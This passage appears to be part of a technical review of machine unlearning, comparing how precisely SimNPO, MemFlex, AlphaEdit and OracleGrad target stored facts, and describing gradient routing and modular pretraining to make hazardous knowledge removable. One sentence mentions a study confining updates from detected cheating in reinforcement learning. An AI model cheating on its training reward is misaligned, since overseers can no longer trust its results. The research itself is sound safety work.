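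The AUC can also be high when many of the weights in the set are wrong. If a set includes the entire forget region and 10% of the remaining weights, the AUC is at least 0.9. The region makes up 15% of the model, so for every 100 weights in the model, the set contains 15 from the region and 8.5 from outside it, which means 36% of its members are wrong.

### Forgetting without finding the weights

The team tested three existing methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and may change any weight. MemFlex chooses modules in which the gradients for the data to forget and the data to retain point in different directions. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits one MLP matrix in each of five early-to-middle layers. The team chose those layers based on earlier work and did not run causal tracing. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which is given the location of the forget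 region and changes only that region. It raises the model's error on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to retain.

The table gives results for e-mail addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns show the percentage of tokens the model still gets right.

| Method | Addresses to forget | Data to retain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
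| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers and preserved the other data, but the weights it changed were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Its AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of data and both models. To give each method its best chance, the team computed several scores and reported whichever produced the highest AUC. The scores were based on the size of each weight's change, whether it reversed the change made when the model learned the data, and whether it exceeded the change the same method makes in a control model.

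Even SimNPO's slight advantage over chance may not come from targeting the data to forget. SimNPO's AUC rose in every case when the team also counted the retain region as correct, for example from 0.515 to 0.519. It should have fallen if SimNPO had singled out the forget region. SimNPO seems to have changed the weights that store any of the invented people slightly more than the other weights.

In the larger model, MemFlex suppressed the e-mail addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad, again with an AUC of 0.500. However, on the retained data, the probability of the right tokens fell to almost zero, although they still ranked first. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, whereas OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

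#### Why the scores are so low

OracleGrad's high AUC follows almost directly from its design, so it mainly shows what score a well-aimed method could reach. It is also easy to see why other methods score low. Suppose a method changes a fraction $f$ of the forget region and nothing outside it. Ties count as half, so ranking by the size of the change gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{f}{2}$$

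A method that changed exactly a tenth of the region would score only 0.55. AlphaEdit can reach only a small part of a region spread across nearly the whole network, so it could not have scored well. The team therefore also measured AlphaEdit and MemFlex within only the components each method edits, and their precision was no better.

The forget region also contains much more than the data to forget. It was trained on texts about roughly 600 people, with up to 27 attributes each, whereas each test concerns one attribute of 100 people. If those 100 answers depended on a tenth of the region's weights, a method that found only those weights would again score 0.55. The AUC therefore measures whether a method finds the right region, but provides little evidence of whether it finds the weights for particular facts.

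### Leaks after further training

To test whether the data were gone, the team trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people it had memorised. They then asked it 200 times about each of the 100 people it was meant to forget, and counted a leak if the right answer appeared at least once. For e-mail addresses, OracleGrad leaked the least, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the data. The team concludes that unlearning is more likely to erase knowledge, rather than hide it, when the changes to the model are precise.

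The results for numerical data don't fit this conclusion. SimNPO, whose AUC was near chance, was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also leaked data about largely the same people, which suggests that some data are hard to remove by any method.

OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its training objective, so its success can't be credited to location alone. Lee and colleagues compared true and wrong regions, but their comparison did not include further training. Running OracleGrad on an equally large wrong region and repeating the leak test would provide the missing control.

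### Limits of imposed storage

Randomly scattered weights may be unlike the places where models store facts on their own. Ordinary training might concentrate a fact in certain neurons or layers, and methods that look for such structure would not find it in these models. Ordinary training might also spread a fact more widely, and the team acknowledges that memory in ordinary models may not be very localized. They also tried regions made of whole neurons and attention heads, which memorised about as well, but used scattered weights for the main experiments because this requires no assumptions about a model's architecture. A low AUC on these models is therefore weaker evidence about naturally stored facts.

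The test also scores the weights a method changed, which may not be the ones a researcher would identify as the fact's location. SimNPO, for example, does not specify a location. An unlearning method could even locate a fact correctly but suppress it by changing weights elsewhere, which Lee and colleagues' experiments show is possible. Scoring each method's ranking of the weights before any unlearning, as Chang and colleagues did for neurons, would test localization itself.

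### Confining knowledge during training

If developers can choose where a model stores something, they can choose a place that is easy to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the masking technique with this aim. It leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only which parts learn from which data. In ordinary training, the gradient at a unit $v$ is a sum over the units $u$ that it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the training example $i$:

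$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the example from teaching anything along that route.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1 + w_2$ on biology text, where the correct output is 1, and the weights start at 0.3 and 0. If examples labelled as biology can update only $w_2$, training on them raises $w_2$ to 0.7 and leaves $w_1$ at 0.3. Deleting $w_2$ then returns the output to 0.3, the output of $w_1$ alone.

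Now suppose the model trains on an *unlabelled* biology example. The output is already correct, so the example changes neither weight. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If the developers had discarded the labelled examples instead, the output would still be 0.3 and the unlabelled example would train $w_1$. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to data filtering (removing the unwanted text before training), because labels for harmful text are never complete. In practice absorption is partial, because the model trains on some unlabelled examples before the chosen region has learned anything.

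Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. They added neurons, routed tokens from those stories to the new neurons, deleted these neurons after training and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When labels were incomplete, this removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did. But performance on the other stories also fell, and it fell further the more data they routed.

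In a larger experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the region was not exclusive to virology. Fine-tuning on web text for 32 steps removed most of the general damage. After further training on two virology passages, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on web text. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, which shows that the region had absorbed more than those words.

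#### Masking weights and measuring leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of weights instead of those of activations. Masking activations also alters what the remaining weights learn, and it still lets some of the unwanted data update weights outside the chosen region. Their version reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

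- Text labelled for removal passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

The second rule addresses exclusiveness directly, since it trains the model to work without the region. Completeness depends on how much of the unwanted knowledge is stored outside the region, which the team calls leakage. To measure it, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering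 out only the labelled Spanish would give 100% leakage by definition, because the model would still train normally on all the unlabelled text.

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. As absorption predicts, gradients from unlabelled Spanish text updated the reserved weights much more strongly than gradients from English text did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size does not fully explain the low leakage.

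They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. This model matched those in Wybitul and colleagues' study of entanglement in size and share of biology text. After the removal, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data at any given level of general performance. Both it and the most strictly filtered model needed 350 steps of further training to reach an ordinary model's performance on biology, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 50.

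Prediction loss rose by as much as it would have with 5% to 6% less training compute. The models also lost some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, more than when only the biology articles were filtered out. All these results concern prediction loss because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

#### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the method to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each specialist subject has its own small module beside every MLP. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and updates the shared weights with a probability the developers choose. A higher probability makes the model more competent in the subject but leaves more of that competence in the shared weights, where deleting the module doesn't remove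 it.

The tests measure performance as a compute ratio. A value of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio for retained topics averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. Removing one topic's module lowered the ratio for that topic to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. The ratio for all other stories was 0.94, so the modules reduced general ability only slightly.

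An 800-million-parameter model gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues got the five versions they tested from one training run, whereas filtering would have needed five. When they removed half of the labels, deleting a module removed considerably more than filtering did.

The gap between the ordinary model and the one without its virology module widened with model size. But even with the module removed, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones. The robustness test allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining, and a determined user could use more. How to train such a model to follow instructions is an open question, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

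*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning by confining updates from detected cheating to an adapter that is deleted afterwards.

#### Shared neurons, separate combinations

A module for every subject is practical only if developers can list the subjects in advance, and strict separation keeps a model from combining what it learns from different sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan address both problems in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others in each layer. Each article activates the shared neurons and 100 from the pool, which a random-number generator selects based on the article's title.

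Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's own 100 neurons. Updates from other articles interfere with learning in the shared neurons, so the article's own neurons learn the fact first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that recur across articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

To unlearn an article, the team ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article instead. This mostly removed facts found only in the unlearned article while mostly preserving facts found in several articles. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

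No pool neuron is exclusive to an article in this design. On average, each is used by 6 million × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles. The combination of neurons is specific to the article, since two articles share on average only 1.25 of their 100 neurons in each layer. Switching to another combination removes the article's facts from the model's answers without changing any weights, so anyone with the weights and the title could switch back and recover the facts. Setting the article's neurons to zero would be permanent, but in each layer about 70% of the other articles would also lose at least one neuron.
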